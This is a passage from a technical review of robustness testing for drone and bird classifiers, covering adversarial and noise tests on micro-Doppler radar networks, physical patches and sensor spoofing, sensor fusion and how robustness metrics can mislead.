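The best-known test of this kind used radar recordings of people rather than drones. In *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification*, Czerkawski, Clemente and colleagues (2022) took 1,752 public recordings of people walking, sitting down, standing up, picking up an object, drinking and falling. They trained two networks of different designs on half of the recordings and tested them on a quarter. The networks labelled 86% and 89% of the clean test recordings correctly.

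Projected gradient descent, with 20 steps and changes of at most 0.1 to any input value, reduced both scores to zero by steering every recording to a wrong label. An attack that only hid the information would have left a score of about 17%, the rate expected from guessing among six activities.

The same networks were also sensitive to small shifts in time, which do not change the activity recorded. Czerkawski and colleagues shifted each recording by up to 20 steps of 4 or 8 milliseconds and scored the networks on the worst shift. Accuracy fell to 0.76 and 0.77. One network labelled a recording of a person picking something up as sitting down at shifts of 5, 9, 13 and 17 steps but not at the steps between, which suggests that it relied on features at particular places in the image.

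Shifts along the frequency axis had a larger effect. When a shift moved the image of a person picking something up away from zero speed, both networks classified it as walking with very high confidence. They apparently relied more on overall speed than on limb motion to recognise walking. A drone classifier could make a similar mistake if the drones in its training data mostly flew at similar speeds.

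The table shows the effect of adversarial training, and of a different kind of input called the cadence-velocity diagram:

| Network and input | Clean, ordinary training | Attacked | Worst time shift | Clean, adversarial training | Attacked | Worst time shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, spectrogram | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| B, spectrogram | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
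| A, cadence-velocity | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| B, cadence-velocity | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

With spectrograms, adversarial training helped only partly and made network A much worse at handling time shifts. When the training data also included time-shifted copies, network A scored 0.90 on clean recordings, 0.32 under attack and 0.81 under the worst shift. The shifted copies did not improve the smaller network B's score on clean recordings.

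The attacks also transferred, with images optimised against one ordinarily trained network cutting the other's accuracy to 0.39 or 0.41. After training on both attacked and shifted copies, the networks scored 0.86 and 0.80 on such images, but only 0.69 and 0.64 when the attack used an adversarially trained substitute. The choice of substitute mattered as much here as it did with the photographs.

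(The clean scores may be slightly flattering, because Czerkawski and colleagues balanced the split by activity and don't mention keeping each person's recordings on one side of it.)

### Why discarding phase helped

A cadence-velocity diagram shows how often a movement repeats at each speed. To make one, the processor takes each row of the spectrogram, which follows a single frequency shift over time, applies a second Fourier transform, and keeps only the magnitude of the result.

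If *F*(*c*) is the transform of a row at cadence *c*, delaying the row by a time τ changes it to *F*(*c*) · e^(−2πi*c*τ). The extra factor has a magnitude of 1, so the delay changes the phase but not the magnitude. A bird that beats its wings five times a second produces a peak at a cadence of five whether the recording starts on an upstroke or a downstroke. The magnitude stays exactly the same only if no movement enters or leaves the recording at its edges, which is probably why small losses remain in the table.

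Discarding phase therefore prevents the network from relying on when something happens, which had caused some of its mistakes. Czerkawski and colleagues suggest that this pushes it towards features that generalise better, leaving the attacks less to exploit. That is plausible, but part of the gain in robustness may come from a difference in scale. A Fourier transform adds up many columns, so values in the new diagram can be much larger than in the spectrogram, and limiting the attacks to changes of 0.1 may then allow a relatively smaller change. Czerkawski and colleagues don't explain how they scaled the two inputs.

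### Nine ways to degrade a spectrogram

Zhou and colleagues used the same collection of indoor activities and added radar recordings of swimmers. They applied nine corruptions rather than a worst-case attack. Some stretched, blurred or shuffled the frequency axis; others dropped, masked or stretched parts of the recording in time; and two weakened the signal relative to the background.

When they stretched a recording of someone walking, they kept the implied speed between 1.0 and 1.6 metres per second, so that the result was still a possible walk. A test on drones could usefully set the severity in the same way, by keeping the implied rotor speed within the range of real rotors.

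They scored each version of a network by its errors under corruption, divided by the errors of an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, a standard image network. A score below 1 is therefore an improvement:

| Version of ResNet-18 | Indoor: clean accuracy | Indoor: corruption error | Swimming: clean accuracy | Swimming: corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.8% | 1.00 | 88.7% | 1.00 |
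| Cadence-velocity input | 93.5% | 1.30 | 78.5% | 1.71 |
| Adversarial training | 94.8% | 0.73 | 87.2% | 0.78 |
| Masked and time-warped training copies | 95.8% | 0.70 | 90.9% | 0.73 |

Adversarial training reduced errors under eight of the nine corruptions indoors and all nine in the water, but lowered performance on clean data by 1 to 1.6 points. Training on the masked copies worked slightly better, partly because masking was also one of the test corruptions.

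The cadence-velocity input made the results worse overall, which seems to contradict the earlier result. Indoors, it cut errors from a raised background by 72%, but it roughly doubled errors when parts of the recording were missing. Zhou and colleagues explain that their swimming clips often contain only part of a stroke, so there is no complete cycle to measure. A simpler reason may also be that they kept the phase. Their formula has no step that discards it, and they describe the transform as losing no information. Keeping the phase would have removed the property that made the earlier networks insensitive to timing.

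High accuracy also hid a heavy reliance on the background, which was visible in maps of the pixels that most influenced ResNet-18's output. In clips of floating swimmers, the model seemed to classify by how much of the image was empty. The infrared drone detectors that learned to use on-screen text had a similar flaw.

### What a weaker signal costs

Distance is the obvious corruption for drones. Echo power falls with the fourth power of range, so moving a target from range *R*₁ to *R*₂ lowers its signal-to-noise ratio (the strength of the echo relative to the noise) by 40 · log₁₀(*R*₂/*R*₁) decibels. Doubling the range lowers the ratio by 12 decibels, and quadrupling the range lowers it by 24.

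Dale and colleagues simulated this with 966 spectrograms, half of birds and half of a single drone model. After training on strong signals, AlexNet labelled 99.0% of the test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 95.5% with enough added noise to imitate twice the range, and to 81.3% at four times the range. Accuracy fell more for drones than for birds, because the network had learned to identify drones by the lines that rotors add to the image, and a drone whose lines have disappeared looks much like a bird. The strongest of these lines was about 15 decibels weaker than the echo from the drone's body. If the body stands 45 decibels above the noise, the line stands 30 above it, but only 6 after a loss of 24 decibels.

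Training on noisy copies recovered most of the lost accuracy. Dale and colleagues lowered the signal-to-noise ratio of 57% of the training images by 12 decibels and that of most of the rest by other amounts, which raised accuracy at the simulated fourfold range to 92.4%. They chose this mix based on its performance on test data, so the gain is probably a little overstated.

Deeper networks did worse. In the heaviest noise, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 fell to about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, while AlexNet stayed near 80%. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite on people. Indoors, a shallow network made 61% more errors under corruption than ResNet-18. Both datasets are small, and a developer can't infer robustness from a network's depth.

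In *Tackling the Effect of Noise*, Agrebi, Neyt and Horlin (2025) also used a model of how the signal-to-noise ratio falls with distance. Their network works on the raw radar signal instead of an image, and its F1 score stayed above 0.9 over a broad range of simulated noise. Processing the signal in blocks of 100 samples made the network noticeably more resistant to noise. The distance at which a given signal-to-noise ratio occurs depends on the radar and the target. For example, a drone that reflects a sixteenth as much energy gives the same ratio at half the distance.

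Added noise also doesn't fully simulate distance, as Dale and colleagues warn. A radar beam widens as it travels, so at long range it picks up more clutter and more often covers two targets at once. *Detection of sUAS in Urban Environments using Multi-Antenna Micro-Doppler Radar* (2026) compares measurements of small drones with and without a clear line of sight. The drones were held still while their propellers turned. Obstacles weakened the signature overall but affected the higher frequency shifts most, a pattern that adding noise of equal strength at every frequency does not reproduce.

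Real flights confirm the general trend. In *A Review of Automatic Classification of Drones Using Radar* (2023), Ahmad, Rogers and colleagues ran an experimental classifier on recordings from 25 live trials. The trials included several types of drone, and more than half of the flights were beyond 3 kilometres. The classifier's recall fell substantially as the measured signal-to-noise ratio declined.

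### Newer tests on drones and birds

*Feature-Level Robustness of Physics-Guided Micro-Doppler Descriptors for classification of Drones and Birds* (Mustafa, Liaquat and colleagues, April 2026) avoids the problem of impossible images by adding noise to the raw signal before calculating the spectrogram, so the noise passes through the same processing as an echo. Its public dataset covers six types of drone, six species of bird and a set of plain metal reflectors. The researchers reduced each spectrogram to five numbers, such as how evenly the energy spreads over time, and gave these to two conventional classifiers.

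| Condition | Support vector machine | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Phase errors of 10 degrees | 0.908 | 0.882 |
| Noise ten times as strong as the signal | 0.783 | 0.831 |

The decline is gentle, but the sample is small. After setting some recordings aside, Mustafa and colleagues had about 95 left for these scores, in five groups of 19, so one misclassified recording changes a group's accuracy by about 5 points. They also chose the five numbers partly because they stayed stable under the same noise, and they seem to have retrained the classifiers at each noise level. If so, the scores measure how much information survives the noise, not how well a classifier trained on clean signals would perform on noisy ones.

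Another concern is that the drone recordings were on average more than four times as long as the bird recordings. Mustafa and colleagues noticed this, cut every spectrogram to at most 32 time steps and excluded any padding from the calculation. But one of their most useful measures, temporal entropy, has a maximum of log *n* for a recording of *n* steps, and heavy noise pushes it towards that maximum by evening out the energy over time. If the bird recordings were more often the short ones, temporal entropy would partly reflect recording length, and noise would hardly reduce its usefulness for telling birds from drones.

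The noise levels can't be compared directly with those of Dale and colleagues. A Fourier transform concentrates a steady tone at one frequency but spreads the noise over all of them, so a transform over 2,048 pulses raises the signal-to-noise ratio by up to 33 decibels. The same recording can therefore have a ratio of −10 decibels in the raw signal and +23 in the spectrogram.

Larrat and Sales (2025), in *Classification of Flying Drones Using Millimeter-Wave Radar*, report a much more dramatic result with two drones and a mechanical bird. They added random noise with about a hundred times the power of the signal and scored four networks by how well they ranked each class above the others, where 0.5 is chance. Three networks scored 0.49 or 0.50, while a transformer scored between 0.92 and 0.98. As they describe the designs, only the transformer begins by rescaling its input, which might explain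 some of its advantage. They tested only one strength of each kind of noise, and their "impulsive" noise, meant to imitate occasional bursts, affected every sample, so the test can't show where any network begins to fail.

All of these tests use random degradation. Worst-case studies of radar classifiers still concentrate on other targets. *Adversarial Attacks on Gait Recognition Based on Radar Micro-Doppler Signatures* (Yang and Yang, 2026) tests attacks on networks that recognise people by their walk, and *Adversarial Attack on Automotive Radar Point Cloud Classifiers* (Hadad, Stainvas and Bilik, 2025) tests attacks on networks for automotive radar. A search found no comparable test of a classifier that separates drones from birds.

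### From people to drones

A drone classifier that uses the same kinds of network and image is very likely to fail under a worst-case attack too. The exact scores are much less likely to carry over, because indoor recordings of people have six classes and strong echoes, while an airport radar must separate two or three classes using faint echoes.

Drone classifiers may well be less sensitive to time shifts, because rotors turn throughout the recording, whereas a fall happens only once. The benefit of the cadence-velocity diagram depends on the radar, because measuring a cadence requires more than two spectrogram columns per cycle. Rahman and Robertson's birds beat their wings up to six times a second, which would require more than 12 columns a second. The spectrograms of Dale and colleagues have about four, so a diagram made from them would not show such wingbeats correctly, however robust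 such diagrams proved on people.

A drone benchmark should therefore start from raw echoes and the radar's settings rather than finished images. Testers could then add noise before the processing and limit the search for worst-case perturbations to physically possible signals. As with ten-pixel drones, the perturbation budget has to suit the target, because the strongest rotor line in Dale and colleagues' data had only about 3% of the power of the body's echo.

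A benchmark should hold back whole types of drone for testing, as well as whole recordings. *AirGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that recognised more than 98% of the examples of each type of drone and bird when its training data included them all. After training on only two four-rotor drones and two kinds of bird, it recognised 66.78% of the examples of six-rotor drones and 4.49% of those of a larger electric aircraft.

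The public data used by Mustafa and colleagues meet some of these needs, since they include raw signals and a dozen types of drone and bird. But 130 recordings are too few for researchers to hold back several types and still measure small losses. Researchers also have to check simulated noise against flights at increasing distances and behind real obstacles, with the drone's own GPS recording its position. Birds are harder to label, since somebody has to fit them with trackers or follow them with a camera.

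Finally, the benchmark needs many hours of data from ordinary airspace. Ahmad and colleagues' radar tracked between 6,500 and 11,200 objects an hour at six sites, nearly all of them birds, vehicles and other things that were not drones. Their classifier was 97% accurate in the live trials but still raised 3.4 false alarms an hour, a rate that a balanced set of 966 spectrograms could not have revealed.

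## Physical deception and sensor spoofing

An attacker outside the airport fence can rarely edit a system's data, but can change the objects in front of a sensor or the signals that reach it. Tests of such deception are rarer than tests of digital attacks, and their results are harder to compare because the tester doesn't control every pixel.

### Where a deception enters

Light or radio waves travel from an object to the sensor, which measures them and records the result as data. Deceptions differ in where they enter this chain:

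| Kind | Where it enters | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike | The object | The object resembles something else |
| Altered object | The object's surface or shape | Someone has optimised its appearance to make a model err |
| False signal (spoofing) | On the way to the sensor | The signal gives a false picture of what is there |
| Jamming | On the way to the sensor | Interference drowns the real signal |
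| Altered data | After the sensor | The recording no longer matches the measurement |

*SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on sensors, defines spoofing as making a sensor produce measurements that seem legitimate but are wrong. It lists denial of service, which includes jamming, separately. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) similarly distinguishes coarse attacks that only disrupt a measurement from precise ones that inject a chosen signal. The difference matters to an operator because a jammed sensor usually shows that something is wrong, whereas a spoofed one can appear to be working normally.

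Encryption can protect data travelling from the sensor to the computer, but it can't expose a false signal, because nothing authenticates the measurement itself. *Sensor Security* (2022) explains that the signals a sensor picks up from its surroundings are unencrypted, so the sensor can't tell a genuine input from a fake one.

A gull over a runway is a look-alike for a drone. If the classifier labels it a drone, that is an ordinary false alarm, because the object, the signal and the data are all genuine and nobody intends to deceive.

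A bird-shaped drone is also a look-alike, and the camera records it accurately. Its maker may have chosen the shape to deceive people or to avoid disturbing wildlife, but the sensor data would be the same either way. Testers should therefore record intent separately from the kind of deception. Showing the picture to a person helps to distinguish a look-alike from an altered object. A car with an optimised pattern on its roof still looks like a car to a person, but a bird-shaped drone may fool the operator as well as the classifier. If it does, asking the operator to confirm the alert won't help much.

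A false radar echo is spoofing because it indicates an object where there is none, even though the radar may be working properly and measuring a real radio wave. If a tester instead adds the same echo to a recording, the classifier may receive identical numbers, but the test uses altered data. It shows how the software would respond to such an echo, but not whether anyone could produce one.

### Why digital success may not survive outdoors

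In a digital test, the detector receives the image *x* plus the change δ exactly as the program calculated it. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *PADetBench*, write the input to a physical test as

*x* + *T*₂(*T*₁(δ))

where *T*₁ turns the digital pattern into a physical one and *T*₂ is the camera's conversion of that back into pixels. Both steps lose information, and the loss varies with the conditions:

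- Distance averages away detail. When a 35-centimetre drone is ten pixels wide, each pixel covers about 3.5 centimetres of it.
- A flat surface that faces 60 degrees away from the camera appears half as wide.
- Changes in light alter the brightness and colours that the camera records.
- Motion during the exposure smears neighbouring points into one another.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured some of these losses with 30 printed patterns meant to hide people from a detector. The detector's average precision recovered from 60% to 85% as the camera moved back to 9 metres, and the attacks also weakened in brighter light. Software defences scored 30 to 50% lower at some viewing angles than at others. The test used 540 images, or 18 per pattern, so it is better evidence that these conditions matter than of how much each one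 matters.

This trend was measured only up to 9 metres, so it can't establish whether such patterns would be harmless at an airport. A person 1.7 metres tall at 9 metres fills about 70 times the angle of a small quadcopter at 130 metres, so most of the pattern's detail would presumably disappear at that distance. But so would most of the detail that the detector needs to recognise the drone, and small objects seemed easier to attack in the digital tests.

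Testers can't assume that an attack will fail outdoors. Wang and colleagues made a physical version of the pattern they had used to test ARMOR, the training method for detecting cars from above. The digital version looked unrealistically sharp and bright, but the physical one was nearly as effective. They then used palm-sized model cars to add motion blur, which might have spoiled the pattern, but the undefended detector's confidence was still only 0.11, compared with 0.59 for the one trained with ARMOR.

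The ranking of attacks can also change outdoors. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared several arrangements and found that the one that worked best digitally was not the best outdoors. A tester who used digital results to pick a single worst case for an outdoor trial could pick the wrong one.

*REAP* (2022), a benchmark that inserts simulated patterns into real driving scenes, describes printing and photographing a pattern as the most realistic test method, but notes that such tests are small and that research groups have used different printers. Simply pasting a pattern into an image is easy to repeat but ignores physical constraints.

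### PADetBench and the value of a random pattern

Two outdoor photographs never have exactly the same light, shadows and camera position, so these conditions may cause an apparent difference between two attacks. Lian and colleagues avoid this problem by using CARLA, a driving simulator built on a game engine. They put each attack's pattern on the same simulated objects, then render the same views in the same weather. The main comparison uses 7,200 images per attack, covering every combination of three objects, three locations, ten kinds of weather, five distances and sixteen viewing directions. They tested 23 attacks and 48 detectors.

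They measure success by the share of recall that the detector loses:

attack success rate = 1 − (recall under attack / recall on clean images)

Recall suits attacks that hide objects, but it takes no account of false alarms.

Attacks on vehicle detection reduced average recall by up to half. The best attack had a success rate above 70% against some detectors, while others stayed below 20%. Attacks on person detection were much weaker. Ten of them had a median success rate between 0 and 7% across detectors, and some detectors found people more easily with the pattern than without it. Lian and colleagues suggest that many of these patterns are flat and work only under particular conditions, whereas the stronger patterns for vehicles account for the vehicle's three-dimensional shape.

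The benchmark also includes a random pattern as a control, which many physical tests lack. The table shows recall for four detectors on 100 simulated views of a car, from camera positions across a hemisphere around it. For each detector, the last column gives recall with the most damaging of eight optimised patterns.

| Detector | No pattern | Random pattern | Most damaging optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
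| Faster R-CNN | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| VarifocalNet | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| YOLOv8 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DDQ (transformer) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

By the formula above, the random pattern, which was not optimised, has a success rate of 47% against Faster R-CNN. Only two of the eight optimised patterns were more effective. Much of Faster R-CNN's apparent weakness to attack is therefore a weakness to unusual-looking cars. In a physical test without a random control, all of the loss would have appeared to come from the optimisation.

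Many attacks did worse in the benchmark than in the papers that introduced them. To find out why, Lian and colleagues repeated some of the original tests without the rain, snow, fog, darkness and distant views. The results then matched the published ones almost exactly. The strongest attack cut YOLOv7's score from 93 to 41, compared with a published figure of 42. The original results were therefore sound but came from easy conditions. Lian and colleagues add that their benchmark includes newer detectors, which are harder to fool.

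This second reason deserves some scepticism because most of the patterns were optimised against older models. DDQ's perfect score shows only that these eight patterns failed against it under these conditions. As with DINO, a pattern optimised against DDQ itself might succeed.

The simulator's realism is another open question. The comparison of artificial and real weather showed that a convincing appearance is not enough, so it doesn't settle the question that the images look real enough for Lian and colleagues to challenge readers to pick out the simulated ones from a set that is entirely simulated. A sample of the simulated tests would need to be repeated outdoors to check that the attacks and detectors rank in the same order.

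PADetBench covers vehicles, people and traffic signs, but not drones. Its method would suit drones well, since SimD3 already renders them in a game engine. A drone version would need much longer distances, sky backgrounds, real birds' flight patterns and the random control.

*Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can make radio-based drone detectors miss a drone. The tests were done in an office, at 3 to 7 metres, with idle drones. *SoK* warns that papers on sensor attacks tend to assume conditions that favour the attacker, which may exaggerate how practical the attacks are.

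### Scoring a spoofing test

Average precision on single frames is a poor measure of how well a detector withstands spoofing. A false echo in one frame is a nuisance, but one that the system tracks can send responders to the wrong place. Defenders need to know whether the system missed a real drone or tracked a false one, whether it detected conflicts between its sensor readings, and how long it took to recover.

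Suppose that a team carries out 40 ten-minute runs with one real drone in each, and that half of the runs include a deception. The other half are otherwise identical and serve as the control. The results, invented for this example, might look like this:

| Measure | Control runs | Deception runs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the system never tracked the drone | 1 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| False tracks per hour | 0.9 | 5.4 |
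| Runs with a warning that sensors disagree | 2 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Median time to recover | Not applicable | 40 seconds, with 4 runs never recovering |

The deception accounts for about three of the four missed drones, since the system missed one without it. The warnings also have to be compared with the control, because a system that warned constantly would score 20 out of 20 in the deception runs and be useless. The system gave no warning in 11 deception runs, and these are the most worrying because the operator had no reason to doubt the screen.

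Recovery time runs from the end of the deception until the system has dropped every false track and is following the real drone again. The four runs in which the system never tracked the drone, and so never recovered, must be counted as times longer than the test, because leaving out the worst failures would make the median look better. In 40 seconds, a racing drone flying at 80 kilometres per hour covers almost 900 metres.

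The team should decide in advance how close a track must be to a drone, and for how long, to count as a match. Otherwise, a system that finds the drone ten seconds before the end of a run could count as a success. The team should also include runs with no drone. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* reports that a change to a detector's output layer, meant to make its confidence more meaningful, increased the number of boxes it drew in frames without a target. A test in which a drone is always present would miss most of that fault.

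A team can do many of these runs by replaying altered recordings, but this tests only the software. Field trials also test the sensors and operators.

### When a second sensor helps

The benefit of a second sensor depends on which error the first one makes. In a system where the radar points the camera, a false radar echo points it at empty sky, which gives the operator a reason to doubt the track. But if the radar misses a drone, it doesn't point the camera there. If the radar finds 90% of drones and the camera confirms 90% of those, the system confirms 81% of all drones. The camera reduces false tracks but leaves more drones unconfirmed. To catch drones that the radar misses, the camera would have to search the sky independently.

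An empty picture is also weaker evidence of a false echo when the camera is less reliable. Suppose that half of the suspicious radar tracks are real drones and half are false echoes. In clear air, the camera finds 90% of the real drones and wrongly reports a drone for 2% of the false echoes. If it reports nothing, the probability that the echo is false is 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.10), or 91%. In fog that reduces the camera's detection rate to 30%, that probability falls to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.70), or 58%, only slightly above the initial 50%. A system that treats every empty picture as proof of a false echo would dismiss real drones in fog.

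Sensors that search independently can make up for each other's misses if they fail for different reasons. Suppose two cameras each miss 10% of drones. If the misses are unrelated, both cameras miss a drone only 1% of the time. If half of each camera's misses come from fog that blinds both, they both miss it about 5.3% of the time. Something like this may have happened at Gatwick in 2018. According to reports cited by Levy Birkental and colleagues, dense fog and light rain made both the visual and the thermal cameras much less effective, and the police could not confirm whether a drone was still there.

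Visible-light and infrared cameras are therefore a weaker combination than they might seem. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* treats cameras, microphones and radio receivers as roughly independent because they measure different physical phenomena, but considers visible and infrared images correlated. Infrared still helps at times. In Anti-UAV300, the drone is visible only in infrared in 4.6% of frames and only in visible light in 0.26%, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation*. On that footage, adding infrared to visible light therefore helps much more than the reverse.

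Radar and cameras have less in common. *Machine learning classification of drones, birds, and bird-like drones* (Nucum, 2025) combines them to distinguish quadcopters, birds and bird-like drones. One classifier uses the radar's micro-Doppler signature, a version of YOLO uses the camera image, and the system merges their decisions. Nucum trained the radar classifiers on simulated spectrograms and collected real recordings of all three kinds of target to test the combined system.

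Bird-like drones are a good test of sensor fusion because cameras and radar respond to different properties. A drone's outline may mislead the camera's classifier while its moving parts still produce a radar signature unlike a bird's. If the radar signature also resembles a bird's, both sensors lead to the same wrong label, and merging their decisions makes the system more confident in it.

Results on ordinary targets are encouraging. *A Deep Learning Approach for Drone Detection and Classification*, which uses radar and camera recordings from field trials at different times of year, reports performance of 98% for drones and 94% for birds with both sensors. Combining the sensors helped most where one alone struggled. Radar can also do fairly well without the rotor signature, its most distinctive clue. In *Data-driven classification approaches for radar bird-drone surveillance*, which uses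 564 drone flights and 932 bird tracks over Birmingham, England, the classifier was more than 98% accurate for drones with a visible rotor signature and about 90% accurate for drones without one. The error rate was therefore at least five times as high without the signature, and a camera would be most useful in those cases.

### Noticing that sensors disagree

A fused system can give a sensible answer but fail to warn the operator that its sensors contradict each other. Suppose each of two cameras assigns belief to "drone", "background" and "don't know", in shares that add up to 1. One camera assigns 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the other assigns 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Their conflict is the sum of the products of their opposing beliefs, 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.65.

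The table shows how three published rules would combine these beliefs:

| Rule | Drone | Background | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Averaging after a discount for conflict | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Dempster–Shafer | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.03 |

(The discount here multiplies every belief by 1 − 0.65 and moves the rest to "don't know".)

Although the two cameras contradict each other, Dempster–Shafer, a standard rule for combining evidence from independent sources, gives a result with less uncertainty than either camera's reading. Only the discount turns the contradiction into uncertainty that could trigger a warning.

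*Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* tested its conflict discount on Anti-UAV300 and found no measurable difference from plain averaging. The paper convincingly explains that a drone is present in nearly every frame, so the cameras almost never contradict each other. A camera that finds nothing also reports complete ignorance instead of a belief in "background", which makes the conflict zero. This prevents a blinded camera from overruling a working one, but it also means that the system registers no disagreement if a deception hides the drone from one camera. A benchmark for spoofing would need recordings in which the sensors contradict each other. It would also need a system that distinguishes between a camera that found nothing but would have detected a drone if one were there, and a camera that could not see.

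More elaborate fusion has not yet proved worthwhile. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* found that Dempster–Shafer fusion did no better than averaging the sensors' probabilities. It also tested a rule that temporarily ignores a sensor when its uncertainty is high, but the rule preserved accuracy only when it rarely took effect. Averaging seems a reasonable default for choosing the label, with a separate check for disagreement between sensors.

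That check must confirm that both sensors are tracking the same object. *Alignment-Aware and Reliability-Gated Multimodal Fusion for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) notes that common fusion methods often fail to match positions between sensors that differ in resolution, perspective and field of view. AVID's cameras are misaligned, so a box can easily miss a small target. If the radar is tracking a drone while the camera is tracking a gull beside it, both labels are correct, and the warning should indicate that the sensors have different targets.

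## How robustness is scored, and how scores mislead

A single robustness test can produce several failure rates, depending on which drones the tester counts. Suppose a detector finds 900 of the 1,000 drones in a set of original images. After an attacker alters the images, the detector finds 450 of those 900 and still misses the other 100.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under test (here, recall) | 450 / 1,000 | 45% |
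| Absolute loss | 90% − 45% | 45 points |
| Relative loss | 45 / 90 | 50% |
| Attack success rate | 450 hidden / 900 first detected | 50% |
| Share of all drones missed | 550 / 1,000 | 55% |

All five figures are correct, but an airport should care most about the last one. The attack success rate leaves out the 100 drones that the detector missed even without an attack, so a detector that misses many drones in normal use can still have a low rate.

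The relative loss equals the attack success rate here only because the detector still missed all 100 of those drones under attack. If it had found 50 of them in the altered images, recall under attack would be 50% and the relative loss 44%, while the attack success rate would stay at 50%. PADetBench calculates its "attack success rate" from the two recall figures, so that metric is a relative loss. It can be negative when a pattern makes objects easier to find.

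Losses are also hard to interpret without the scores before and after the attack. If an attack cuts one detector's recall from 90% to 60% and another's from 50% to 40%, the second loses less in both absolute and relative terms, but the first still finds more drones.

Relative losses are especially hard to compare when scores are close to zero. In the heaviest artificial fog, the clear-trained detector scored close to zero on drones of every size. The fog-aware detector that Levy Birkental and colleagues trained still worked a little in that fog. It lost 86.8% of its mAP on small drones, 84.6% on medium ones and 76.9% on large ones, which suggests that the fog did affect detection of small drones disproportionately.

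### Curves and worst cases

A test at one fog level or one perturbation budget gives only one point on a detector's performance curve. The curves of two detectors can cross, so the choice of budget can decide which one looks better. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found this in rankings of image classifiers. When they moved the budget away from its standard value, 17 defences tested on one set of small photographs shifted by at least five places.

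They draw the whole curve by searching, for each image, for the smallest change that causes an error. The numbers below are invented, and give the size of that change in grey levels for two attacks on five images:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

With a budget of 5 levels, attack A succeeds on images 1 and 3 and attack B on images 1 and 2. A tester who used only one attack would report that the model withstands it on 60% of images. Together the attacks succeed on three images, which lowers the figure to 40%. A third attack might lower it further, so any such figure is an upper limit on the model's true robustness.

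Averages over many attacks can hide the one that works. Zheng and colleagues, whose printed patterns weakened with distance, also ran a much larger digital test of defences against patches that hide people. The table gives the average precision for people, in percent, for four of the nine defences they compared across 11 detectors:

| Defence | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 |
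| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| Zmask | 56.7 | 6.4 |

The top three defences have average scores within a point of each other, but their worst-case scores are 15 points apart. Worst-case scores can also mislead, because they can only fall as testers add attacks and detectors. Zmask's came from a detector that averaged 4.6 without a defence, while its worst score with YOLOv3 was 62.8. A buyer should therefore look at the worst case for the detector they plan to use.

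PAD took about 30 seconds per image, which is far too slow for live video, but neither column shows this. Zheng and colleagues also warn against scoring a defence by how accurately it locates the patch. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, whose accuracy was only average.

### From frames to tracks

An operator needs to know whether the system tracks a drone, while most of these scores count single frames. Suppose that a tracker starts a track when the detector finds the drone in at least three of five successive frames. If the detector finds it in each frame with probability *p*, and the frames are independent, the probability of a track is

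10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

The terms cover exactly three, four and five hits. If misses are instead fully correlated, the detector finds the drone in all five frames or in none, and the probability of a track is just *p*. The table applies both assumptions to two recall figures from the fog benchmark:

| Condition | Frame recall | Track, independent frames | Track, fully correlated misses |
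|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 0.919 | 0.995 | 0.919 |
| Fog, β = 0.07 | 0.382 | 0.287 | 0.382 |

Assuming independence makes the system look better in clear air and worse in fog, because the rule raises probabilities above one half and lowers those below it. Over a longer period, however, the assumption makes the system look better in fog too. A hundred frames, or four seconds of video, contain 20 separate groups of five. The chance that at least one group starts a track is 1 − 0.713²⁰, or 99.9%, if frames are independent, but stays at 38.2% if misses are fully correlated.

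Misses in fog are probably closer to the correlated case. Five frames take a fifth of a second at 25 frames per second, and in that time the fog, the drone's distance and its contrast with the sky barely change. Simulated fog is even more regular, since the program applies the same pattern at the same density to every frame.

An attack can have the same effect. Winter and colleagues distinguish attacks that tailor a change to one image from universal attacks, which apply the same change to every image. Zheng and colleagues optimised their patches over many images, with variations such as rotation and scale. A pattern that hides an object in one frame will therefore often hide it in the next. Noise that a program redraws for every frame is much closer to the independent case.

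False alarms can be correlated too. If noise triggers the detector independently in 5% of frames, the three-in-five rule cuts that to about 0.1%. But a gull that looks like a drone in one frame will probably look like one in the next, so the rule won't remove it. Measuring how correlated the errors are requires running the tracker on whole videos, which Levy Birkental and colleagues did not do.

### Thresholds and false alarms

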